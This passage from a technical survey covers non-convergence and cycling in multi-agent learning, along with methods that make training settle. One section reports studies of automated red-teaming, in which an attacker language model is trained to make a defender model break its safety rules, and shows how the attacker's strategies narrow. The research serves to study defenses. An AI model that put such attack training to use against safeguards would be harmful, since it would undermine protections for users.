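The arms race produced the best controller, even though it discarded past opponents. In its worst case, this controller produced about 8% more power than the standard strategy, while other controllers produced 32% and 39% less in theirs. However, Quick and colleagues picked each scheme's best controller by testing its checkpoints against that scheme's adversaries. A developer who kept the last network instead could have got a much worse one. The schemes also collected data differently. Two used six parallel simulations and self-play used one, so the comparison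 does not isolate the effect of the choice of opponents.

### Attackers that narrow

Co-training can also go wrong without any sign of a cycle. In automated red-teaming, an attacker language model writes prompts meant to make a defender model break its safety rules, and both models learn from the results. Several studies from 2026 found that the attacker settles on fewer and fewer approaches. If the two models behaved like players in matching pennies, the attacker would instead switch approaches whenever the defender learned to resist the current one, and would eventually return to the first.

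Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, alternated between updating the attacker and the defender. The models' rewards fluctuated at first and converged after about 500 steps, while the attacker collapsed onto a narrow set of approaches. Two methods that encourage varied word choices did not solve the problem. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept word choices varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged. Converged rewards therefore do not show that the models have reached the equilibrium assumed by a safety theorem for such games.

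Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the attacker's loss of diversity in three runs. After each update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 test goals. Tava measured how different the prompts for the same goal were and divided the result by the same measure for the untrained attacker, so 1 means no loss of diversity. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63.

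All three runs trended downward over the long term, but unevenly. One run rose to 1.41 after its first update and another to 1.66 after its second. The first of these later fell to 0.66, rose to 0.83 over the next two updates, and fell again, a stretch that could look like an oscillation on its own. Part of the decline comes from longer prompts, which tend to score as more alike. Comparing prompts of similar length raised the final values to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava decided to stop after seeing intermediate results, which can make the statistical intervals look too favourable.

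A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested whether the defender's learning causes the narrowing:

| Training | Diversity after 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender learns too | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender learns, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker narrowed even when the defender never changed, so the narrowing does not require a changing opponent. A learning defender seems only to have delayed it. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the first two runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before their training differed.

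Tava suspects that the attacker kept using similar prompts because its reward depended only on whether an attack succeeded, so training favoured whatever already worked. In the first 12 iterations, prompts that resembled a recent success succeeded about 13 or 14 percentage points more often than others. This advantage was about the same just after a defender update as at other times, so the updates were not making the most successful recent approach the least successful, as a cycle would require. Each defender update was also small, at about 12 optimiser steps, and a stronger defender might have pushed the attacker to try different prompts.

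In the follow-up, the attacker's most common approach alternated between two types even though the defender was frozen. If the defender had also been learning, this alternation could easily have been mistaken for a response to its updates.

### What would show a limit cycle

Training can converge even when the payoff matrix is cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, but a learner with a suitable rule can still converge to playing each a third of the time. Training can also keep cycling among strategies even if no three of the saved checkpoints happen to beat one another in a circle.

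To demonstrate a limit cycle, developers would need to show that the policy itself returns to its earlier behavior. They could extend Schaul and colleagues' measurement of churn by comparing each checkpoint's actions with those of all earlier checkpoints on a fixed set of situations. In a cycle, the disagreement would repeatedly rise as the policy moved away and fall as it came back. To rule out a neutral orbit, they would also have to show that the policy reaches the same loop from different starting weights and after a disturbance.

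None of the studies above reports all of these tests. The Go and Core War results are good evidence that strong agents can beat one another in cycles, and the wind-farm controllers lost skills and relearned at least some of them. The best-supported examples of stable limit cycles under policy gradients are still the linear-quadratic games of Mazumdar and colleagues, where each player had two parameters. Testing for a limit cycle in a large network would mean repeating the same training run many times, each time for long enough to complete several cycles. A single run like AlphaStar's takes 44 days.

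## What no learning rule can guarantee, and what can replace equilibrium

Repeating a training run many times can show whether one learning rule settles in one game. Theorists have asked more broadly whether any rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, and they have ruled this out for several large classes of rules. The results below are ordered from the narrowest class to the widest, and none of them excludes convergence entirely.

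### Mixed equilibria under regularized learning

The narrowest class is follow-the-regularized-leader, which includes the replicator dynamics. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that under these dynamics an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play only if it is strict, meaning that every player has a unique best response. A strict equilibrium is pure, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. The result covers finite games with any number of players.

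The conservation of volume described earlier rules out attraction to an equilibrium that uses every action. Equilibria that leave some actions unused need a more careful argument because some score differences there are infinite.

Rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game have no pure equilibrium, so these learners cannot settle on an equilibrium in either game. In a coordination game where two players earn 1 each if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, the learners can settle on either pure equilibrium but not on the mixed one. The theorem does not apply to time averages or to rules outside the family, such as the optimistic methods that converge in zero-sum games.

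### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, considered the much wider class of uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's next change of strategy can depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Fictitious play, the replicator dynamics and ordinary policy gradient are all uncoupled. The definition does not require players to be rational or even to try to raise their payoffs.

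Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. One of their two proofs uses Jordan's game, in which three players form a ring and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each of the two actions with probability ½.

Suppose that player i earns aᵢ for playing its first action while the next player plays its second, and 1 for playing its second while the next player plays its first. In Jordan's game every aᵢ is 1. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1, and is indifferent between its actions only if player 1 plays its first action with probability a₃/(a₃ + 1). If only a₃ changes, rising to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability of playing its first action rises from ½ to about 0.524, although its own payoffs are the same. The other two players'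 equilibrium probabilities stay at ½.

A rule that converges in both games must leave player 1 at rest at 0.524 in the new one. Under an uncoupled rule, player 1 behaves identically in the two games, so it also stays at rest at 0.524 in the original game, where it ought to move back towards ½. The same is true for every a₃ close to 1. Player 1's own probability therefore doesn't affect how player 1 moves, so the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The other two diagonal entries are zero for the same reason, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. Gradient learners face the same obstacle at mixed equilibria, but here it comes only from the players' lack of information.

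The theorem assumes a smooth rule under which small displacements from the equilibrium die out exponentially, and it requires convergence across a whole family of games. Uncoupled rules that converge exist for families of zero-sum or potential games, where a player's own payoff function carries information about the others'. Hart and Mas-Colell also mention a rule by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that stays near equilibrium most of the time but leaves its neighbourhood infinitely often.

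Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can also reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 if the game has one. For example, each player could repeat its action if nobody changed between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response, and otherwise pick an action at random. Once the players have played the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. But this amounts to blind search, so with ten players, ten actions each and a single pure equilibrium, it would take about 10²⁰ rounds on average.

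### Games with no acceptable resting point

Finite games always have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but a game between networks, whose losses are complicated functions of their weights, may have none. In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020), Alistair Letcher constructs an example with two players and one parameter each. Both losses grow without limit as the parameters do, which would guarantee a minimum for a single smooth loss. But in Letcher's game, the only point where both gradients are zero is a maximum of each player's loss with respect to its own parameter. Any algorithm that avoids such points must cycle or diverge.

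The Hopf model with positive μ can be read as another such game, and its players end up on a limit cycle. No learning algorithm can reach an equilibrium in these games, because at every point at least one player could do better by moving.

Letcher also gives a game whose only critical point is a minimum for both players. The feature that makes it a minimum lies inside a ball of arbitrarily small radius σ, and outside the ball the game does not depend on σ. An algorithm that follows local gradients therefore gets no information about the minimum until it enters the ball. Both examples have only two parameters and do not show how often games between large networks have these properties.

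### A ring of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, allow the players to know every payoff and to coordinate their moves. They require only that the rule be continuous, deterministic and dependent on nothing but the current strategies. Their game comes from a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, and the row player's payoff is first in each cell:

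| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row plays 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Each step from one cell to the next in this order, and from the last cell back to the first, changes one player's action and leaves that player's payoff the same. Every mixture of two neighbouring cells is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies.

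A learning rule can end every run at an equilibrium and still let the players keep circulating through states that are not equilibria, however small the disturbances are. Consider a rule that moves every pair of strategies straight towards the equilibrium (1, 1), slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. If the players are at (2, 2) and a tiny disturbance shifts them towards (1, 1), the rule carries them off the ring of equilibria and through states where the row player could do better, until they reach (1, 1). Further tiny disturbances can then push them around the ring and back to (2, 2), because the rule does not move players who are at an equilibrium, and the cycle can repeat.

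A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. Milionis and colleagues prove that in this game, no rule of the kind they allow has a chain recurrent set that consists of exactly the equilibria. If one did, the ring of equilibria would have to attract the whole strategy space, and a set that does so must have the same Conley index as the space. In this case the index counts holes. The ring has a hole and the strategy space does not, so some states must stay away from the ring forever.

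The ring depends on exact ties between payoffs, so almost any small change in the payoffs breaks it. Milionis and colleagues show that in games without such ties, the chain recurrent set of the straight-line rule is exactly the set of equilibria.

The impossibility result also extends to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it holds for ε up to about 0.09, and for smaller ε it holds throughout a small neighbourhood of the game. However, it only rules out a chain recurrent set that consists of exactly the approximate equilibria. In most of the neighbouring games, the straight-line rule still takes every run to an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one. Its chain recurrent set differs from the set of approximate equilibria only because the rule moves players away from the other approximate equilibria.

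### Why a continuous rule cannot pull a box onto a loop

In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) find a similar loop in a game with continuous actions. They study first-order Nash equilibria, a weaker kind of equilibrium that researchers often use when payoffs are not concave. At such an equilibrium, no player's gradient points in a direction in which that player can move, so the gradient must be zero inside the permitted range but may point outwards at its edge.

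In their game, player 1 picks a point x in a cube with sides from 0 to 1, and player 2 picks a point y in a second such cube. Player 1 receives

φ(x) + ½|x − y|²,  φ(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂

and player 2 receives the negative of this. Player 2 therefore wants to match player 1, and x = y at every first-order equilibrium. The points that qualify are the centre of the cube and a closed loop of six edges. On the edge (t, 0, 0), for example, the gradient of φ is (0, t − 1, −t). Its first entry is zero, and the other two can only push down coordinates that are already at their minimum.

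No continuous rule can leave every point of the loop fixed and also bring the whole box of possible strategies into a thin tube around the loop after N updates. Suppose one did. The box has no holes, so a film can be stretched across the loop inside it, like soap film on a wire. Applying the rule N times may stretch and fold the film but cannot tear it, because the rule is continuous. The film's rim stays in place because the rule leaves the loop fixed. The whole film must then lie inside the tube, which is impossible because a film with this rim has to cover the hole in the middle of the loop, and the tube leaves that hole open.

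Soleymani and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. It covers changing step sizes, as well as momentum, extragradient and optimistic methods if the extra variables these methods store return to the same fixed value at every equilibrium. The obstacle remains for sufficiently close approximations and for small changes to the game. It also rules out any Lyapunov function that falls at every step outside the target and reaches zero exactly on it. Quadratic payoffs are the simplest that allow such a loop, because with linear payoffs in a zero-sum game on a box, the set of first-order equilibria has no holes.

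The theorem requires a single number of updates, N, that is enough from every starting point. A rule can fail this test even if every run converges, so the theorem does not show that training will cycle. The theorem also applies to a single learner climbing φ, because its stationary points are the same: the centre and the points on the loop. With small steps, φ keeps rising until this learner stops, so the learner cannot cycle. But the centre is a saddle point, and however large N is, some run that starts near it will still be moving towards the loop after N updates.

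Here the centre would make the rule fail even without the loop. A continuous rule cannot split a box into two separate pieces, so it cannot pull the whole box uniformly onto a target made of separate parts while holding every part fixed. The same applies to an ordinary coordination game, which has three separate equilibria.

The points on the loop are also poor equilibria. If player 1 moves a distance δ along its edge while player 2 stays put, player 1 gains ½δ². A first-order test does not detect this gain because the gradient is zero. An algorithm that did not stop at these points would serve player 1's interest.

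The theorem does not cover randomized or discontinuous rules, or methods that converge to one selected equilibrium or keep moving along the set of equilibria. It therefore does not apply to most deep reinforcement learning, which estimates gradients from random samples. But noise does not guarantee convergence, and Cauvin and colleagues found that it drove learners away from mixed equilibria.

### When the obstacle is computation

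Finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. No known algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the game's size. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) concludes that simple learning rules cannot in general converge quickly to an equilibrium, since even a central algorithm with full knowledge of the game cannot efficiently compute one. A simple rule could still converge slowly, with each update quick to compute but exponentially many updates needed.

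Biggar and colleagues ask whether a rule can eventually converge in every game if each update must be computable in polynomial time. The straight-line rule's updates almost certainly cannot be computed that quickly. One update gives the direction of a line that contains the target equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time. If computing the update also took polynomial time, so would finding an equilibrium, and PPAD would collapse into P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

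They also analyse a second rule, which divides the strategy space into regions and leads play from each region to its own equilibrium. If its updates could be computed quickly, randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A third result covers any convergent rule that comes with a Lyapunov function, a score that improves with every step. If both the rule and the function could be computed quickly, finding an equilibrium would become a local search, and PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS. Researchers widely believe that none of these consequences holds.

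Biggar and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that any efficiently computable rule that converges in every game would imply P = PPAD. They also explain why a proof may be difficult. The usual method would be to assume that such a rule exists, compute its steps from various points, and use them to find an equilibrium. However, they construct a convergent rule that defeats this method. At every point the method checks, the rule takes the same step as a well-known dynamic that is easy to compute, and almost everywhere else it jumps straight to an equilibrium. The steps checked therefore give no information beyond what the well-known dynamic already provides.

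### Learning that simulates a computer

Gabriel Andrade, Rafael Frongillo and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2023 that no-regret learning in games can simulate universal computation. For any computer program, there is a game and a starting point from which the strategies of learners using the replicator dynamics, a no-regret rule, carry out the program's steps. Soleymani and colleagues cite this result as evidence that little can be inferred from equilibria about long-run behaviour.

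Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every game and starting point, whether the learners will ever reach a given set of strategies. Unlike chaos, this undecidability rules out a general method of prediction even when the starting point is known exactly. A simulation can confirm that the learners reach the set, but if they have not reached it yet, running the simulation longer may never settle the question.

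The practical importance of this result is uncertain. Such a simulation has to store information in the exact values of the strategies, and rounding errors and sampling noise would probably destroy that information. The theorem also concerns specially constructed games.

### Equilibria for joint play

Since learning rules can't be guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, one option is to aim for a weaker target, such as a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own action, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

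Shapley's game has a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator picks each of the six cells on the game's cycle with probability ⅙. If the mediator tells the row player to play 1, the column player is equally likely to play 1 or 3. The row player expects ½ from obeying, ½ from switching to 3 and 0 from switching to 2, so it has no reason to disobey. Each player earns an average of ½ per round, more than at the Nash equilibrium.

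Uncoupled learners can approach correlated equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* shows that joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if the players have no swap regret, meaning that no player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Ordinary no-regret play leads to a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing their instructions. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must appear in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

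These guarantees apply to the history of joint play, and they can hold even if the current strategies never settle. Describing the last iterate requires a different concept.

### Chain recurrence and Conley's theorem

The chain recurrent set is one possible replacement for equilibrium. A state is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0, the system can return to it by alternately following its own motion for at least one unit of time and jumping a distance of at most ε. Fixed points are chain recurrent, as are the states on cycles and Poincaré recurrent paths. Two chain recurrent states belong to the same component if the system can get from each to the other in this way.

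Under the replicator dynamics, the coordination game has five chain recurrent states: the four pure combinations of actions and the mixed equilibrium. Everywhere else, the players' shared payoff rises, and sufficiently small jumps cannot undo the rise. Each of the five states is its own component, and only the two where the players match attract nearby play.

In matching pennies, the players circle the equilibrium on closed loops. A small jump moves them to a neighbouring loop, and enough small jumps can take them from any loop to any other. The entire square of strategies is therefore a single component.

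Charles Conley proved in 1978 that every continuous dynamic on a closed and bounded space has a function that falls along every path outside the chain recurrent set and is constant on each component of that set. Even a chaotic system therefore has a kind of Lyapunov function. Every run approaches the chain recurrent set, and Biggar and colleagues describe this as convergence to objects that are arbitrarily close to cycles. In matching pennies the function is constant everywhere, which agrees with the earlier result that no continuous measure of progress can keep rising there.

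Milionis and colleagues use chain recurrence in their proof but doubt that it is the right tool for describing learning, because a tiny change in the dynamics can completely change the chain recurrent set. In the game xy, every point lies on a circle around the equilibrium and is chain recurrent, but with any amount of damping, only the equilibrium is. Learning rules only approximate what players do, so they prefer a coarser description, the Morse decomposition, which groups states into blocks that persist under small changes to the dynamics.

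### Reading the outcome from the preference graph

Chain recurrent sets are hard to compute directly, but they can be approximated using the preference graph, whose arrows mark the changes of strategy that a single player could make without loss. The approximation uses the graph's sink equilibria, also called sink components, which play can move around in but never leave.

Under the replicator dynamics, if one player mixes two actions while everyone else plays a pure action, probability flows towards the better of the two. Each arrow with a positive gain is therefore a path of the dynamics from one pure combination to another. Pure combinations are fixed points, but a tiny jump is enough to start play along the next arrow, so nodes that can reach one another by arrows belong to the same chain component. An attractor that contains one node also contains every node that play can reach from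 it, so it contains at least one whole sink component.

The coordination game has two sinks, one for each matching combination, while in matching pennies all four nodes form a single sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite work by Biggar and Iman Shames that links the graph closely to the attractors of the replicator dynamics. In several classes of games, the sinks determine the attractors completely. As with the ring in Shapley's game, changing the payoffs without reversing any arrow does not change the prediction.

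Standard graph algorithms find all the sinks in time proportional to the size of the graph, but the graph can be enormous. The graph for a game with ten players and ten actions each has 10¹⁰ nodes, and two neural networks that play StarCraft have far too many possible strategies to list.

### Ranking agents with α-Rank

Developers can instead treat each saved agent as a single action and build the graph from a win-rate matrix. Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues took this approach in 2019 when they introduced α-Rank. In its simplest form, it imagines a population of m players who all use the same agent. Occasionally one of them tries a different agent. If the newcomer's win rate against the current agent exceeds the current agent's win rate against the newcomer by Δ, the newcomer takes over the population with probability

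(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

and otherwise dies out. If Δ is zero, the probability is 1/m. The parameter α controls how strongly the population responds to differences in win rates. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run.

When α is very large, the population almost never switches to a weaker agent, so it follows the arrows of the graph into a sink component. In the earlier win-rate matrix, the averages of the three checkpoints rose steadily, although B beats A, C beats B and A narrowly beats C. At such an α, each checkpoint gets a score of one third, because the population keeps moving from A to B to C and back to A.

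With α = 1 and m = 50, however, C scores 63% and the other two score 18% each. A's narrow advantage over C now takes much longer to spread, so the population spends most of its time with C. The choice of α determines whether the result looks like a cycle or a ranking with a clear winner.

Sampling noise can matter just as much. A's 55% win rate against C over only 200 games could be due to chance. If C actually wins 51% of its games against A, the arrow between them reverses, C becomes the only sink, and its score at large α rises from one third to nearly 100%. A developer should check whether the ranking survives small changes in the win rates before relying on it. When populations play different roles, the number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of populations, as it does in the preference graph.

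### Treating the dynamics as the prediction

Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2019 that the long-run behaviour of learning should replace the Nash equilibrium as the "meaning" of a game. For the replicator dynamics, Biggar and colleagues define this meaning as the distribution over attractors that results from a given probability distribution over starting strategies. In the coordination game, players who start from uniformly random strategies would end at each of the two pure equilibria half the time.

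Such a prediction describes what learners do in games where they never reach an equilibrium. Unlike a list of equilibria, it also indicates which outcome to expect when a game has several. It can also give a better estimate of payoffs. Biggar and Papadimitriou recount a result by Robert Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied a family of games like Jordan's and found that players on the six-step cycle can earn arbitrarily more than at the Nash equilibrium.

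One objection is that the prediction depends on the learning rule. In matching pennies, the replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium, multiplicative weights move towards the boundary, and an optimistic method can converge. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, so the behaviour depends on both the game and the rule. Biggar and Papadimitriou partly answer this objection by showing that the replicator and best-response dynamics have the same stable cycles, but their result covers only two rules and one kind of behaviour. Neural network training need not follow the replicator dynamics even approximately, because each update affects many situations at once.

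It is also unknown how much computation the prediction requires. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that one polynomial-time algorithm can list the replicator's attractors and that another can determine which attractor a given starting point leads to. Both conjectures are open. The second could be true even though learning has been proved able to simulate a computer, because the undecidable behaviour could take place inside a single attractor. In that case, knowing the attractor would tell us little about what the learners do inside it.

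In some games, the prediction is too broad to be useful even when it is easy to compute. All nine strategy combinations in rock-paper-scissors belong to one sink component, so the graph excludes no outcome. The Nash equilibrium gives the time average of play under the replicator dynamics, which the sink component does not. The prediction is more informative in games where learners abandon many bad strategies, because it shows which strategies can survive.

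## Methods that make training settle

The replicator dynamics never settle in rock-paper-scissors, but developers can choose a different learning rule. No smooth rule that uses only a player's own payoffs can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, so some methods work only in certain games, usually zero-sum ones, and others settle only near the equilibrium.

### Averaging policies instead of weights

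With averaging, developers keep the same learning rule but deploy the average of the iterates instead of the last one. In Garrido-Merchán's run of fictitious play, the last iterate had an exploitability of 1, while the time average had reached 0.005. The players were still rotating through strategies, but averaging cancelled the rotation. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends the link between low regret and a convergent average from two-player zero-sum games to networks of many players whose payoffs always sum to zero. In Shapley's game, which is not zero-sum, the average also keeps moving.

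Averaging the weights of saved networks does not produce the average of their policies. Suppose a policy for matching pennies has a single weight θ and shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Two saved versions have θ = 10 and θ = −2, so they show heads about 100% and 12% of the time. Picking one of them at random before each round gives heads 56% of the time, which has an exploitability of 0.12. Averaging the weights gives θ = 4, which shows heads 98% of the time and has an exploitability of 0.96.

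Weight averaging can fail more completely in networks with hidden units. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(s, 0) − max(−s, 0), which equals its input s. Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the output. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero, so the resulting network ignores its input. Averaging works better for checkpoints whose weights are close together, because a small change in the weights changes the policy almost linearly. Checkpoints from opposite sides of a cycle are usually far apart.

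The network also has to be chosen at random once per game and kept until the game ends. If one saved agent always moves left twice and another always moves right twice, choosing between them at random before each move would produce one left and one right half of the time, which neither agent ever does.

Training against past opponents approximates training against their average policy. If each opponent is drawn at random from the saved checkpoints, the learner's expected reward is its average reward against them, which equals its reward against the averaged policy. A learner that finds a best response to this pool and then joins it is doing fictitious play with whole networks in place of actions. This helps explain why facing more past champions cut the number of cycles by 77% in the Core War experiment. The guarantee applies to the pool, but the newest network is only a response to that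 pool and can be as exploitable as the latest action in fictitious play.

Population methods choose the mixture by solving the small game that the saved agents play against one another. For the three checkpoints in the earlier win-rate matrix, which beat one another in a cycle, the equilibrium plays A and C four ninths of the time each and B the remaining ninth. This mixture wins half its games against each of the three. The developer then trains a new agent against the mixture, adds it to the population and solves the game again. The new agent may expose a weakness in the mixture, which is guaranteed to win at least half its games only against agents already in the population.

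All these methods need storage and computing time. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) describes averaging as prohibitive for large language models because developers would have to store and run every past version of the model. Training one network to imitate the past versions avoids this but adds imitation errors.

### Looking one step ahead

To make the last iterate converge, the learning rule itself has to change. Extragradient makes each player take a trial step, calculate the gradients at the resulting point, and then apply those gradients from where it started. In the game f(x, y) = xy, where x minimises and y maximises, the trial step is

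x̂ = x(t) − ηy(t),  ŷ = y(t) + ηx(t)

and the real step uses the opponent's trial position:

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηŷ = (1 − η²)x(t) − ηy(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx̂ = (1 − η²)y(t) + ηx(t)

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any learning rate η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.61 times its starting value in 100 steps, whereas plain gradient updates increase it to about 1.64 times its starting value.

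The new terms, −η²x(t) and −η²y(t), pull each player towards zero. Plain gradient steps would produce the same terms if the game had extra curvature (η/2)(x² − y²). Look-ahead thus creates the damping that xy lacks, but this damping is weak when η is small. With η = 0.01, the same reduction takes about 10,000 steps instead of 100. Each step also requires two gradient calculations.

Optimistic gradient methods avoid the second calculation by reusing the previous gradient. The x player moves by −η(2y(t) − y(t−1)), where 2y(t) − y(t−1) is a straight-line forecast of y at the next step, and the y player does the same with x. If the first step is an ordinary gradient step, the distance again falls to about 0.61 after 100 steps at η = 0.1. The method stops converging once η exceeds about 0.58, a lower limit than extragradient's. Optimistic multiplicative weights applies the same idea to probabilities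 by counting the most recent payoff twice.

Cai and colleagues review how fast these methods converge in zero-sum games. After t steps, the last iterates of extragradient and the optimistic gradient method are within a constant times 1/√t of equilibrium, and in the worst case they do no better. Versions that also pull the players back towards a fixed anchor converge at a rate of 1/t, the best possible for methods that use only gradients. The last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, even though its time average converges at a rate of 1/t.

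Sampling noise is a more serious problem for look-ahead. If every gradient in the xy game has an independent error with standard deviation s, each extragradient step removes a fraction of about η² of the squared distance to the equilibrium, while the errors add about 2η²s². These effects balance when the squared distance is about 2s², however small η is, so a lower constant learning rate slows the players without bringing them closer to the equilibrium. If the game instead has curvature a, ordinary gradient steps remove a fraction of about 2aη, and the squared distance settles near ηs²/a, so a lower learning rate does bring the players closer to it.

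Look-ahead damps rotation but cannot stabilize every unstable equilibrium. In one of Mazumdar and colleagues' linear-quadratic games, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −9.76, −0.54 and 0.01 ± 0.08i. Extragradient could damp the complex pair only with a learning rate above 1, but any rate above about 0.1 makes the direction with eigenvalue −9.76 unstable, so the players would still leave the equilibrium.

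### Turning the average into the last iterate

Cai and colleagues found a general way to make the last iterate of one rule equal the time average of another. Each player runs an ordinary learning rule in private and plays the average of all the strategies the rule has produced so far. The private rule needs to know how each action would have done against the opponents' latest private strategies, but the player faces only their averages. If payoffs are linear in the opponents' strategies, the player can work this out by subtraction. For example, if an opponent's average probability of heads was 0.60 after nine rounds and 0.62 after ten, its tenth private strategy must have been 10 × 0.62 − 9 × 0.60 = 0.80. The player applies the same calculation to its own payoffs, so it does not need to observe the opponent's strategy.

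Applying this to optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games gives a last iterate within a constant times (ln d)/t of equilibrium, where d is the largest number of actions available to any player. In earlier methods with the same dependence on t, errors grew like a power of d instead of its logarithm. The guarantee holds at every step. Cai and colleagues stress this because a guarantee for only the final step would be trivial to achieve by running any no-regret rule and switching to its average at the end.

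If players see only the payoff of the action they took, the proven rate drops to about t^(−1/5), so cutting the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps. Subtraction also magnifies errors, since an error of 0.01 in an average over 1,000 rounds becomes an error of 10 in the estimate for a single round. With neural networks, playing the average still requires storing or imitating past policies, so the reduction only moves this requirement into training. In Shapley's game, the last iterate would wander because the average does.

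### Looking through the opponent's learning

Extragradient uses a forecast of the opponent's position. A player can also account for how its own choice will affect the opponent's learning. Suppose the y player in the game xy expects x to take N gradient steps of size α while y stays fixed. Then x will end at x − Nαy, and y will earn (x − Nαy)y. The gradient of this with respect to y is x − 2Nαy, and the second term pulls y towards zero more strongly the more steps y looks ahead. In continuous time, this pull makes both players spiral inwards, even if x is an ordinary gradient learner.

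Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use this kind of look-ahead to find weaknesses in cooperative agents. An adversary rewarded for a partner's failure can just sabotage the task, so in their method each agent learns only to maximise its own reward, alongside a separate network called a manipulator. The manipulator simulates several of the agent's learning steps, differentiates through them, and adjusts its own behaviour to steer what the agent learns. Developers discard the manipulators after training.

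A longer look-ahead also helped training settle. In rock-paper-scissors, the players at first kept switching between the three actions, as they did under ordinary adversarial training. When Lauffer and colleagues increased the look-ahead, for example to more than eight steps, play converged to choosing each action a third of the time. The same happened in other small matrix games, including one whose mixed equilibrium is otherwise unstable.

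The method has no formal guarantee of convergence. Adding manipulators made one of the algorithms about three times slower, and the researchers needed large batches because estimating gradients through another agent's updates is very noisy. They also avoided PPO because its cap on the size of updates might interfere with these gradients. The manipulator must be able to simulate how the other agents learn from their own rewards. Because the method uses this information, the impossibility theorem for uncoupled rules does not apply to it, but the information is normally available only when one developer trains all the agents.

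### Exploration as damping

Regularization adds curvature directly by rewarding players for keeping their strategies random. In smooth Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(estimate/T), where T is the exploration rate. In continuous time this becomes

dx_a/dt = x_a[v_a − u − T(ln x_a − Σ x_b ln x_b)]

The first part, v_a − u, is the replicator dynamics. The rest lowers the probability of common actions and raises that of rare ones. It has the same effect as adding T times the entropy of each player's strategy, −Σ x_b ln x_b, to that player's reward. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely.

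Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the replicator dynamics have eigenvalues ±i, so the two players' log-odds circle the equilibrium. An entropy term with weight T changes the eigenvalues to −T ± i, so the log-odds spiral in to the equilibrium for any positive T.

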